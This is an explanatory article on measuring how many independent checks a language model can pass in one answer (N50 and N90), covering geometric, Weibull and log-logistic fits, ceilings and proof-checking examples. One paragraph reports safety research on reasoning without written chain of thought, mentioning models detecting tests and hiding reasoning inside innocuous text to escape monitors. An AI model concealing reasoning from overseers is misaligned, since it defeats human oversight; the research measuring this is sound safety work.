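# How many independent checks a model can pass reliably, and how to estimate the N50 and N90 thresholds

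## What N50 and N90 measure

N50 and N90 summarise how many separate decisions a language model can get right in a single answer. They suit tasks in which one mistake makes the whole result wrong, such as checking every line of an invoice or replacing a name everywhere it occurs in a contract. A model may get all the decisions right nearly every time in a list of ten but make at least one mistake in most lists of a hundred, and N50 and N90 locate the decline between those lengths.

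Suppose a model is given a numbered list of sums, such as "417 + 385 = 802", some correct and some not, and has to mark each one true or false. Each verdict is a *check*, one elementary decision that is either right or wrong. The *size*, N, is the number of sums in the list, and a *run* is one attempt by the model at one list. A run succeeds only if all N verdicts are right, so 99 out of 100 is a failure. *Whole-answer success*, written S(N), is the probability that a run at size N succeeds, taken over fresh lists of that size and over the randomness in the model's output.

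N50 is the size at which S(N) has fallen to 0.5, and N90 is the size at which it has fallen to 0.9. Some invented results, with 100 runs at each size:

| Sums in the list | Runs with every verdict right |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99 |
| 10 | 97 |
| 25 | 90 |
| 50 | 76 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 17 |

Here N90 is 25 and N50 is 100, so the *threshold ratio*, N50 divided by N90, is 4. The larger the ratio, the wider the range of sizes at which the model is usually right but not reliable. A ratio close to 1 would mean that the success rate falls from 90% to 50% over a small increase in size.

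The 90 in N90 is a success rate, so N90 is a stricter threshold than N50 and a smaller number. Readers who know dose-response curves may expect the opposite, since the dose that works on 90% of patients is larger than the dose that works on half. Neither label is standard in language model evaluation, where similar thresholds have names like "capacity" or "breakpoint". The N50 used in genetics is an unrelated measure of how fragmented an assembled genome is.

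### Single checks, whole answers and repeated attempts

A model can pass most individual checks but rarely pass all of them in the same answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o met a single formatting requirement 94% of the time. Given ten requirements at once, it met 85% of them on average, but met all ten in only 21% of its answers. This is close to the 20% given by the formula (1-p)^N for N = 10 requirements, if each fails independently with probability p = 0.15.

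N50 and N90 are thresholds on the whole answer, while Kutomanov's "instruction capacity" is a threshold on the share of checks passed. It is the number of word-replacement rules a model can be given while still making, say, 95% of the replacements correctly. For GPT-4o mini that number was about 37 or 38. This is not an N95, because 37 replacements that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would all be right in only about 15% of answers.

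Repeating the same check and taking the majority verdict can raise accuracy. If a model judges a given sum correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent across attempts, the majority verdict of three attempts is right 97.2% of the time. That figure describes the model combined with a voting rule, which uses three times the compute. Voting doesn't help with a sum that the model misjudges every time.

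Repeating whole runs also raises the success rate quickly if any one success counts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, write the chance of at least one success in K independent runs as 1 - (1-A)^K, where A is the success rate of a single run. They gave eight models pairs of mathematics problems and required both answers to be right in the same run. The average success rate was 8.2% for one run and 33.3% when a success in any of up to 128 runs counted. Some of the single-run figures come from earlier work with different settings, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Someone who asks once can expect a success rate near the single-run figure, and repeated runs help only if there is a way to recognise the correct answer.

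Pooling checks across runs overstates a model's reliability even more. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, independently. Over two runs, there is a 56% chance that each problem is solved at least once, but only a 44% chance that at least one run solves both. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, describes a study of generated animations in which each request combined 7 to 14 kinds of requirement. In 8.3% of pools of 32 attempts, every requirement was met by at least one animation, but no animation met them all. N50 and N90, as defined here, apply to a single run without retries.

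### Two meanings of "independent"

The sums in the list are independent because the correct verdict on one does not determine the correct verdict on any other. This is a logical property of the task that the designer can guarantee. Kutomanov makes it the main criterion for measuring load, under which each instruction should determine the correctness of only its own part of the answer, and the parts should not overlap.

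Many tests with a countable load fail this. In one set of coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit of 79 characters per line in 97% and 99% of cases when it was the only style rule. With five more style rules, they kept to it in 2% and 20%. The models may have reached the limit of how many rules they could follow, or the six rules together may have made the code much harder to write. As Kutomanov points out, such data cannot separate these two explanations, and an N50 computed from them would blend both effects.

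The other meaning of "independent" is statistical: an error on one check does not make an error on another more or less likely. No designer can guarantee this, because a model that skips line 40 of a well-made list may attach every later verdict to the wrong sum, so that one slip shows up as dozens of errors. Kutomanov, Amit and colleagues found evidence of something similar when they tested more than 50 models on long answers that a program could score. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right.

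The definitions of N50 and N90 do not assume statistical independence, since S(N) includes the effect of any clustered errors. The assumption matters when someone predicts S(N) from the error rate on single checks instead of measuring it.

### What makes a task suitable

The checks must be atomic as well as logically independent. An atomic check gives no partial credit and doesn't contain smaller checks. "Every line shorter than 80 characters" isn't atomic, because it contains one check for each line of the program.

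The checks should also be about equally hard. When formatting requirements were tested one at a time, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 62% for an exact number of characters to 100% for requirements such as a title, so going from five requirements to ten changes the mix of difficulties as well as the number of requirements. In the list of sums, difficulty is easy to control by fixing the number of digits and the operation.

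A program should score the answers. An answer succeeds only if it passes every check, so a grader that misses a single error can turn a failure into a success. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, a language-model judge rated 65.7% of answers fully correct for ten instructions, while the programmatic check gave 21.3%.

Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, propose what they call mechanical benchmarks, which have synthetic input, an elementary rule, an exact output and no limit on new instances. New instances prevent models from relying on memorised answers, and the evaluator can keep increasing the size until the model fails. The sizes tested need to cover the range where performance declines. Kutomanov mentions a test by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules in which the share of flawless answers was practically zero by 80 rules for all five models, so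 the upper half of the range provided no information.

The hardest requirement is to vary only the size, because a longer list also means a longer prompt and usually a longer answer. This problem arises in the later version of the counting study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), which asked 205 models how many identical symbols a sequence contained. It defined "counting capacity" as the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest value 627. Counting capacity is a 50% size threshold, although a total differs slightly from a list of verdicts because a skipped item and a double-counted one cancel out.

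Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a counting capacity between 320 and 424 when its replies could run to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). In a side experiment with a cap of 128 tokens, the fitted thresholds dropped to between 39 and 65 because the model wrote its counting out in prose until the cap cut it off. Formatting also affects capacity. One model counted the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs. The ranking of models mostly survived such changes, and across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity. But an N50 always applies to a model on a particular task format, and quoting it without the format can mislead readers.

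### Ceiling and floor

Some models occasionally fail even on tiny lists. They add a stray comment that the scoring program cannot parse, or get an easy sum wrong for no apparent reason. The success rate at the smallest sizes, which these failures keep below 100%, is the *ceiling*. If the ceiling is 88%, N90 does not exist, because no size gives 90% success, but N50 may still be well defined.

Isolated slips also make the first wrong answer a bad threshold. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the model gave an exact count at some length beyond its first error. The first size at which the observed success rate falls below a chosen bar is only slightly safer. *R-ConstraintBench* (2025), a test of scheduling under constraints, reports such a "breakpoint", the lowest of 200 difficulty levels at which fewer than 7 of 10 schedules are feasible. A model whose true success rate stayed at 90%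 across all levels would have a 1.3% chance of such a dip at each level, and so roughly a 92% chance of showing a breakpoint somewhere. N50 and N90 refer to the underlying probability S(N), so evaluators estimate them from the results at all sizes together.

The *floor* is the success rate that guessing alone achieves at very large sizes. For a list of separate true-or-false verdicts, it is negligible, since random guessing gets all of just ten verdicts right only once in 1,024 tries on average. A counting task that asks only for the last digit of the total has a floor of 10%, which is still well below one half.

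N50 and N90 may not exist when a task asks only for a single yes/no verdict. Suppose the question is "Are all of these sums correct?" and half of the lists contain an error. A model that has lost track can answer "yes" every time and score 50%. S(N) then falls towards 0.5 but need not cross it, so any estimate of N50 may be due to sampling noise. If nine lists in ten are free of errors, always answering "yes" scores 90%, and N90 has the same problem. Asking for a verdict on each sum, or for the item numbers of all the incorrect ones, removes most of the problem.

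### Why a threshold and not a score

An accuracy score depends on the size the evaluator tested. In the invented table above, the same model scores 97% at one size and 17% at another. Rankings can also depend on size, so Kutomanov argues that comparing models at a single point of difficulty is ambiguous. Kutomanov's examples include a software test in which GLM-5.3 solved 49% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 48% under ordinary conditions, but 43% and 34.5% when they had to switch between unfinished tasks. A threshold expresses the result in units of the task and has no maximum as long as larger instances are available.

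Safety researchers also use such units to measure how much a model can work out without writing any reasoning down, since overseers who read its written reasoning would miss this. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026), from Redwood Research and several partner groups, reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Prompts and output constraints kept the models from reasoning before they answered. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the time a human needs for the question, then found the time at which the curve passes 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a wide 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

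Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a scenario looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex long-term plotting. An average score over 43 benchmarks would not support such a judgement. Human time is a less exact unit than a count of checks, because a language model estimated the times for some of the benchmarks, although the trend looked much the same on questions with measured times only. The three-minute estimate is also a lower bound, because forced short answers may be unnatural for models trained to reason at length, and a model could hide reasoning inside innocuous text.

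Dai and Fan's reason for using 50% is the simplest. It is the only level that treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, so nobody has to tune it. Kutomanov started with thresholds at 95% but moved to 50% because prompts of the same size differ in difficulty. At 50%, the easy and hard prompts offset each other if the differences are symmetric on the log-odds scale, while at 95% the threshold shifts with the assumed spread in difficulty. In one extreme case, a 95% capacity for GPT-4o mini came out as 5,071 words or 1.9 words depending on the number of rules at which the spread was computed. Kutomanov also concedes that 50% is far from working quality. That may not matter much for hidden reasoning, since a model that manages it half the time is already a concern. Someone who wants a contract checked needs higher reliability and will ask for N90, even though it is harder to estimate than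 N50.

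## The geometric model of independent errors

If errors follow a simple enough pattern, an evaluator who knows N50 can calculate N90 without further testing. The simplest pattern assumes that each check has the same probability p of being wrong, regardless of its position or the length of the list, and that errors are statistically independent.

In the list of sums, the model gets the first verdict right with probability 1-p, the first two with probability (1-p)^2, the first three with probability (1-p)^3, and so on. The success rate for the whole list is therefore

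S(N) = (1-p)^N

This is the *geometric model*, in which every additional check multiplies the success rate by the same factor. With p = 0.01, the success rate is 90.4% for 10 sums, 50.0% for 69 and 13.4% for 200.

In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail, the *hazard* is the chance that the next check fails given that all earlier ones were right. In the geometric model, the hazard equals p at every point in the list. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a test of long chains of reasoning steps, uses the formula this way, with a single fitted number for each language model in each subject area.

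### From the error rate to the thresholds

To find the size at which the success rate has fallen to a level s, set (1-p)^N equal to s and take logarithms, which gives N = ln s / ln(1-p). For the two thresholds:

N50 = ln 0.5 / ln(1-p), or about 0.693/p

N90 = ln 0.9 / ln(1-p), or about 0.105/p

The approximations work because ln(1-p) is close to -p when p is small. Liu and colleagues use the same fact to show that (1-p)^N is never more than e^(-pN). For 100 checks at p = 0.01, (1-p)^N is 36.6% and e^(-pN) is 36.8%.

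| Error rate per check | N99 | N90 | N50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 1 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.02 | below 1 | 5.2 | 34.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 69.0 |
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 21.0 | 138.3 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 105.3 | 692.8 |

An N90 of 10.5 means the success rate is just above 90% for ten checks and just below it for eleven. A model with an error rate of 1% has an N50 of 69, but someone who needs 99% reliability can give it only one check at a time.

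The ratio of N50 to N90 is about 6.58 in every row, because dividing the two thresholds cancels ln(1-p), the only term that depends on p, and leaves ln 0.5 / ln 0.9. One measured threshold therefore fixes all the others, which makes the geometric model easy to refute. For the invented results in the previous section, which had an N50 of 100, the geometric model implies an N90 of 15.2. Their N90 was 25, so they cannot come from independent errors at a constant rate.

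When p is small, halving it almost exactly doubles every threshold. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived the threshold formula to show that, as AI progresses, the size of task a model can handle can grow exponentially while the gains in its accuracy on a single check shrink. For example, if N50 doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, single-check accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related point that an error rate is bounded while a horizon is not, and that either may be the better guide to a model's usefulness, depending on the circumstances.

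Sinha and colleagues also assume that a model never corrects its own mistakes. This assumption is unnecessary when a program scores a list of verdicts at the end, because a mistake the model fixes before answering doesn't count as an error, which lowers p. The assumption matters more for agents, which are models that act over many steps, because they may be able to repair earlier work and still succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula only as a baseline.

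### Checks of unequal difficulty

The checks do not have to be equally hard. Suppose the sums come from a large pool in which half are easy, with an error rate of 0.2%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 1.8%. If the evaluator picks each line independently at random, every line has a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, the average of the two rates. A hard sum in line 3 does not make one in line 4 more likely, so the success rate is still 0.99^N and N50 is still 69. In general, S(N) = (1 - mean p)^N.

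Lists with exactly half of each kind have nearly the same N50, at 68.7. Mixing difficulties is not a problem as long as the mix is the same at every list size.

However, the sum on each line has to be selected at random separately. If some lists contain only hard sums and others only easy ones, the errors cluster in the hard lists and the formula no longer holds.

### Shared causes of error

Clustered errors raise the success rate if the average error rate stays the same. For two checks that each fail with probability p, the chance that both succeed is (1-p)^2 plus the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when they tend to occur together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one step would fail in 9.75% of runs. With the correlation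 the paper reports, that rate drops to 8.33% because the two steps fail in the same run more often.

With more than two checks, positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee this. In a constructed example from the same work, all pairs are positively correlated, but the chance of at least one failure is 96%, compared with 87.5% under independence. The success rate rises when a shared cause, such as a confusing prompt, concentrates the errors in a few runs.

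The two-check formula above shows that positively correlated errors make success more likely than the geometric model predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that they make the success rate fall faster. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* also concludes that the geometric model will tend to overestimate success, because one error corrupts the steps after it, but those later errors don't change S(N) since the run has already failed.

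S(N) is exactly the product of the chances of passing each check *given that all earlier checks were passed*. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes these conditional chances from the plain accuracy on each step. The two are the same if errors are independent, but they can differ greatly if one mistake makes later ones more likely.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% until its first mistake and 20% from then on. It gets all 100 checks in a list right 37% of the time, exactly as the geometric model predicts for p = 0.01. But an evaluator who counts all the wrong verdicts will find an average error rate of about 8%. Putting that figure into the formula gives a success rate of about 0.025%, or one list in 4,000. The right p here is the error rate before the first mistake.

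Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, ran a test that helps separate the assumption of independence from the assumption of a constant p. They predicted how often six language models would follow every instruction in a prompt by multiplying the success rates for the individual instructions. When they took those rates from prompts with the same number of instructions, the predictions were off by 1 to 5 percentage points on average. When they used rates from single-instruction prompts, the predictions were off by 15 to 34 points, because instructions became harder to follow as their number grew.

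In that experiment, assuming independent errors distorted the predictions much less than assuming a constant p. The small prediction errors are weaker evidence for independence than they seem, because a prediction can hardly be far off in percentage points when the true success rate is close to zero. The comparison is more informative for GPT-4o, whose 21% success rate on ten instructions is well above zero.

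### Checking proofs with and without a flaw

The geometric model can hold for some inputs to a task and not for others. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) show this for proof checking. They gave language models proofs in a simple logical notation and asked whether each one was correct. If a proof was incorrect, the model had to identify the first faulty line and the kind of error.

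Let f be the false alarm rate, the probability that the model objects to a correct line. To accept a correct proof of N lines, the model must avoid a false alarm on all of them, which has the probability

(1-f)^N

This is the geometric model with p = f. Now suppose the proof is flawed and its first error is at line j. The model has to pass the j-1 correct lines above the error and then notice the error itself. If m is the probability of missing it, the chance of success is

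(1-f)^(j-1) × (1-m)

The formula no longer includes the length of the proof, because nothing below line j affects the answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give an example with f = 0.001, m = 0.01 and an error at line 100, where the chance of success is about 90% whether the proof has 150 lines or 5,000.

The thresholds therefore depend on whether the test proofs contain a flaw, and where. With the same f and m:

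| Test proofs | N90 | N50 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 105 | 693 |
| One error, equally likely on any line | about 194 | about 1,570 |
| One error, always on line 10 | none | none |

In the last case the success rate is 98% at every length, so it never falls to 90% or 50%. In the middle case N50/N90 is about 8 instead of 6.58, even though the model's error rates are constant and its errors are independent. The miss rate m also limits the success rate on flawed proofs, which have no N90 if m is above 0.1.

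A test that uses only correct proofs has the opposite problem, since a model that accepts everything has f = 0 and never fails. This matters in practice because models differ widely in how readily they reject proofs. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the proofs in the main test, while DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 out of 300. An evaluator should mix correct and flawed proofs and estimate f and m separately.

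Asking only for a yes/no verdict changes the formula again. A model that reports a nonexistent error in a flawed proof still gives the right answer, "incorrect", for the wrong reason. Longer proofs offer more chances for this, so the success rate on flawed proofs can rise with length. GPT-4o scored 23% when it had to identify the error and 51% when it only had to give a verdict.

Small differences in the error rate per step have a large effect on how often a model gets through a long proof without error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare checking a proof with filling in hidden parts of one. With 60 lines to check and an error rate of 0.1% per line, the model accepts a correct proof 94% of the time. With 60 gaps to fill and an error rate of 1% per gap, it completes the proof only about 55% of the time (the paper gives 0.54). They suggest that filling gaps has a higher error rate because the model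 must produce correct formulas and rule names, while a checker only has to recognise them.

The error rates in this example are illustrative, but the measured results show a similar pattern. For the ten strongest models, accuracy at proof checking declined only slightly over proofs of up to about 50 lines. Most of the weaker models had close to zero accuracy at gap filling by 30 to 35 lines. The small decline in proof checking is consistent with the geometric model, since an error rate of 0.1% per line would give a 95% success rate at 50 lines.

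Scores were low, however, on much longer proofs. On 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, 41 of them correct, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, the best of the four models tested. Always answering "correct" would have scored 82%. These proofs also had many nested assumptions, so the low scores may reflect harder lines as well as more of them.

### Ord's half-life

Many tasks have no obvious list of checks. For such tasks, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a continuous version of the geometric model that measures task size by the time a human would need. The data come from METR, a research organisation that tested AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

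If an agent has a constant hazard h per minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of t minutes is e^(-ht). It succeeds half the time on tasks of length ln 2 / h, or about 0.693/h. This length is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If it gets through the first hour of a two-hour task without failing, it has a 50% chance of getting through the second.

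Ord's explanation is that a longer task contains more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The subtasks can differ in length and difficulty, as long as the chance of completing a stretch of work depends only on its total length. A 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. This also explains how an agent can manage one day's work but not two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

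The ratios between thresholds are the same as in the geometric model. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon (the ratio is 6.58), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than one minute. METR had measured a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the 90% horizon would reach any given length about 19 months after the 50% horizon does, which Ord rounds to two years.

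Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a constant hazard, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considers the difference within the margin of error, which is reasonable for such noisy data, but one pair of numbers is weak support for a constant hazard.

Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well overall as METR's log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord prefers the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, but ran no formal statistical comparison and says one is needed.

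METR's 50% and 80% horizons had almost identical doubling times, 212 and 213 days. The model predicts this if the hazard halves in that time, since every horizon then doubles. But equal doubling times do not show that the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, halving it at every moment still lengthens every horizon by the same factor, about 1.4. In general, dividing the hazard by k at every moment lengthens all horizons by a factor of k only if the hazard is constant, although Ord says in the web version of the essay that this holds whatever the shape of the curve.

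Ord claims that a constant hazard is roughly right for this set of tasks, and leaves open whether it applies to others. All the tasks had automatic scoring, none involved other agents, and limits on resources were loose. The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its size, because AI systems fail at some puzzles that people solve in seconds and easily do some long calculations. Tasks that take equally long may have different hazards, and averaging over them gives a success rate that declines more slowly than an exponential at long durations. Ord added in February 2026 that agents' hazards probably decline as a task goes on.

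The human results in METR's data do not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data combine people of different ability, which would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

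## Fitting the thresholds to test results

To estimate N50 and N90, an evaluator needs the size, prompt and outcome of every run. Each outcome has to be a success or a failure, so the evaluator must first decide how to count runs that end without an answer. This decision can matter more than the choice of curve. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 language models engineering problems in which the load on a beam or the speed of a spinning disk was a known percentage above or below the point of physical failure. The models were supposed to reject the impossible designs. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams, accepted 2 and returned no answer for the other 15, mostly because it reached the 45-minute time limit. Its success rate is 15% if missing answers count as failures, as in the study, and 60%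 if the evaluator drops them.

Runs on the longest lists of sums are the most likely to hit a time limit, so dropping unfinished runs would inflate the success rate most at the largest sizes and make N50 look too high.

### Results at a single size

Suppose a model gets every verdict right in 13 of 20 runs on lists of 40 sums. The observed success rate is 0.65. Under the geometric model, (1-p)^40 = 0.65, so

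p = 1 - 0.65^(1/40), or about 0.0107

With the formulas from the previous section, this gives an N50 of about 64 and an N90 of about 9.8.

Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works well in small samples, is 43% to 82% for this success rate. Applying the same formulas to both ends gives a range of 33 to 139 for N50 and 5 to 21 for N90.

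These ranges cover only sampling noise. The model never saw a list of ten sums, so the N90 of 9.8 is an inference from the geometric model and not an observation. A more flexible formula shows how much depends on that inference. The *Weibull curve*, from survival analysis, is

S(N) = exp(-(N/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, which is the geometric model again, rises along the list if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Here are three curves that all pass exactly through 65% at N = 40:

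| Shape k | N90 | N50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 79 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 64 |
| 1.4 | 14.6 | 56 |

No number of extra runs at N = 40 can show which of them is right. That takes runs at other sizes.

### Several sizes and the likelihood

With results at several sizes, the evaluator looks for the curve that makes the observed results most probable. If y of the n runs at size N succeed, the log-likelihood of a curve S is the sum over all sizes of

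y ln S(N) + (n - y) ln(1 - S(N))

plus a constant that doesn't depend on the curve. A program tries different parameter values until this sum is as high as possible. With only one size, the maximum is at the observed success rate, which leads back to the calculation above.

In the first section's invented results, the model succeeded in 99, 97, 90, 76, 50 and 17 of 100 runs at list sizes of 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200. The best-fitting geometric curve has p = 0.67%, an N50 of 103 and an N90 of 15.6. It matches the middle of the data but is too low for short lists and too high for long ones. At N = 25 it predicts 84%, compared with the actual 90%, and at N = 200 it predicts 26%, compared with 17%.

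Taking logarithms twice turns the Weibull curve into a straight line:

log(-log S(N)) = k log N - k log s

The slope is the shape k, which is 1 in the geometric model. In the invented results, the left-hand side rises from -2.25 at N = 25 to -0.37 at N = 100, while the natural logarithm of N rises by 1.39, so the slope between these two sizes is about 1.36. A regression with a complementary log-log link, available in most statistical packages, fits the line to all the sizes at once by maximum likelihood. It also gives a slope of 1.36, with an N50 of 100 and an N90 of 25.

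The evaluator can test the geometric model by fitting the same regression once with the slope fixed at 1 and once with a free slope, then doubling the difference in log-likelihood. If the true slope is 1, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the invented data it is 13.1, which confirms that they do not fit the geometric model. Fixing the slope at 1 would barely change the N50 estimate, but it would lower the N90 estimate from 25 to 15.6. *Fitting the psychometric function*, a paper on analyzing perception experiments, warns that researchers who fix the slope often have no justification for the value they choose, and that a wrong value can bias the threshold by an unknown amount.

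### The same regression in biology

Biologists have used this method for decades to estimate how many cells in a population are active, such as how many can start a tumour. In a *limiting dilution assay*, they put different numbers of cells into separate cultures and record which cultures respond. If a fraction λ of the cells is active and one active cell is enough to cause a response, a culture of d cells does not respond with probability (1-λ)^d. Cells correspond to checks, active cells to errors, and cultures that don't respond to runs without an error.

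In *ELDA*, Hu and Smyth (2009) describe software for such assays. It fits the log-log line with the slope fixed at 1, then tests the hypothesis that the slope is 1, which they call the single-hit hypothesis. A slope above 1 suggests that a response takes more than one cell, and a slope below 1 suggests that the cultures differ in their share of active cells or in their sensitivity. For language models, a slope above 1 points to an error rate that rises with the size of the list, and a slope below 1 points to prompts of unequal difficulty.

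These readings are not certain. In one of Hu and Smyth's examples, none of 6 samples with 210 cells formed a tumour, but all 10 samples with 840 cells or more did. The test rejected the single-hit hypothesis (P = 0.004) because the researchers had pooled several experiments with very different tumour rates. Differences between experiments normally flatten the curve, but they can steepen it if they correlate with the dose. An evaluator who tests short lists one week and long lists the next, after the provider has updated the model, could produce the same artefact.

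Hu and Smyth also show why fitting a straight line to the logarithms by ordinary least squares is a bad substitute for maximum likelihood. Their example has five cultures at each of six doses from 100 to 600 cells, with 2, 3, 2, 5, 5 and 5 positive. Maximum likelihood puts the active fraction at 1 in 205, with a 95% interval from 1 in 332 to 1 in 126. Least squares gives 1 in 361, which is outside that interval. It can't use the three highest doses, because they have no negative cultures and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In a test of a language model, it couldn't use any size at which all runs fail.

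Their method is available in the statistics language R, and R Documentation's *Extreme Limiting Dilution Analysis* lists an option for testing the slope. Someone using it for language models should enter the number of failed runs as the "response" and the list size as the "dose", and select the setting for exactly counted cells.

### Logistic regression and interpolation

METR uses a different curve for its time horizons. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it out, METR fits a logistic regression of success on the base-2 logarithm of the time a task takes a human. With list size in place of human time, this is the *log-logistic curve*

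S(N) = 1/(1 + (N/N50)^b)

in which b sets the steepness. N50 is a parameter of the curve, and N50/N90 equals 9^(1/b). The previous section gave METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 59 and 15 minutes. These correspond to b of about 1 and imply a 90% horizon of roughly 7 minutes, compared with 9 minutes under a constant hazard.

The logistic curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the size doubles. This describes many tests reasonably well, but it doesn't follow from any account of how errors arise in a list. No value of b reproduces the geometric model, so the slope of a logistic regression can't be used to test for a constant error rate. The estimated thresholds are also inaccurate if the true curve has a different form. For example, if a model's success rate follows the geometric model exactly with p = 0.01, a logistic fit to its expected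 results at the six sizes above gives an N50 of 62 and an N90 of 11.6, compared with true values of 69 and 10.5.

A third option uses no formula and assumes only that the success rate never rises as N increases. If 18 of 20 runs succeed at N = 20 and 19 of 20 at N = 30, the evaluator pools the two sizes and assigns both a rate of 37 in 40. Once the rates no longer rise anywhere, the evaluator finds the thresholds by interpolating between neighbouring sizes. Yang and Wang plot such curves next to their fitted ones.

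This method avoids fitting a curve of the wrong shape, but each threshold depends on only the few sizes around it, so the estimates are noisier. It also can't estimate thresholds outside the tested range. Its one assumption, that success never rises with length, can fail too, as it can for flawed proofs in the yes/no proof-checking task described earlier.

All four methods applied to the invented results:

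| Method | N99 | N90 | N50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1.5 | 15.6 | 103 |
| Weibull | 4.4 | 25.0 | 100 |
| Log-logistic | 6.5 | 25.8 | 92 |
| Interpolation | 5 | 25 | 100 |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit these data about equally well, with log-likelihoods that differ by only about 1. They give close estimates of N90, which has data on both sides, but their estimates of N99 differ by almost half, because those depend on a few failures at the smallest sizes.

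### How an ignored ceiling distorts the fit

All the formulas so far assume a ceiling of 100%, which is wrong for a model that occasionally fails even on tiny lists. Perception researchers use the term "lapses" for the same kind of error in people, who sometimes blink or press the wrong key however obvious the stimulus is.

Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, show how much one lapse can distort a fitted curve. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of about 50 trials on a visual detection task. If the observer makes no mistakes in the easiest block, the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. If the observer blinks on the last trial of that block and guesses wrong, the slope drops to 0.560, although 49 of the 50 answers in the block were right. This happens because the log-likelihood penalises a failure very heavily where the curve predicts almost certain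 success, and the fit can avoid that penalty only if the whole curve becomes shallower.

The remedy is to let the curve level off below 100%:

S(N) = floor + (ceiling - floor) × F(N)

Here F(N) is one of the curves above, which falls from 1 to 0. For long lists of separate verdicts, the evaluator can set the floor to zero. When Wichmann and Hill allowed a small lapse rate in this way, the fitted rate was 1.4% and the slope returned to 1.062.

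In list tasks, ignoring the ceiling can also hide a changing hazard. Suppose the model from the invented example fails an extra 5% of its runs at every size for reasons unrelated to the sums. On average it would then succeed in about 94, 92, 86, 73, 48 and 16 runs out of 100. A Weibull regression without a ceiling gives a slope of about 1.06 for these results instead of 1.36. The test does not reject a slope of 1, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that errors occur at a constant rate. If the hazard is constant at 1% per check, the same extra failures lower the fitted slope to about 0.86, which looks like a falling hazard.

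If the ceiling is a free parameter and the evaluator tests no short lists, the data can't distinguish a low ceiling from an early decline, and the fitted ceiling may be far too low. Wichmann and Hill therefore restrict the lapse rate to between 0 and 6%. They argue that a person who lapses more often needs encouragement or should be replaced. That argument doesn't apply to language models, which may have a true lapse rate of 12% because they fail to follow the output format. It is safer to measure the ceiling directly by including some very short lists, where almost every failure is a lapse.

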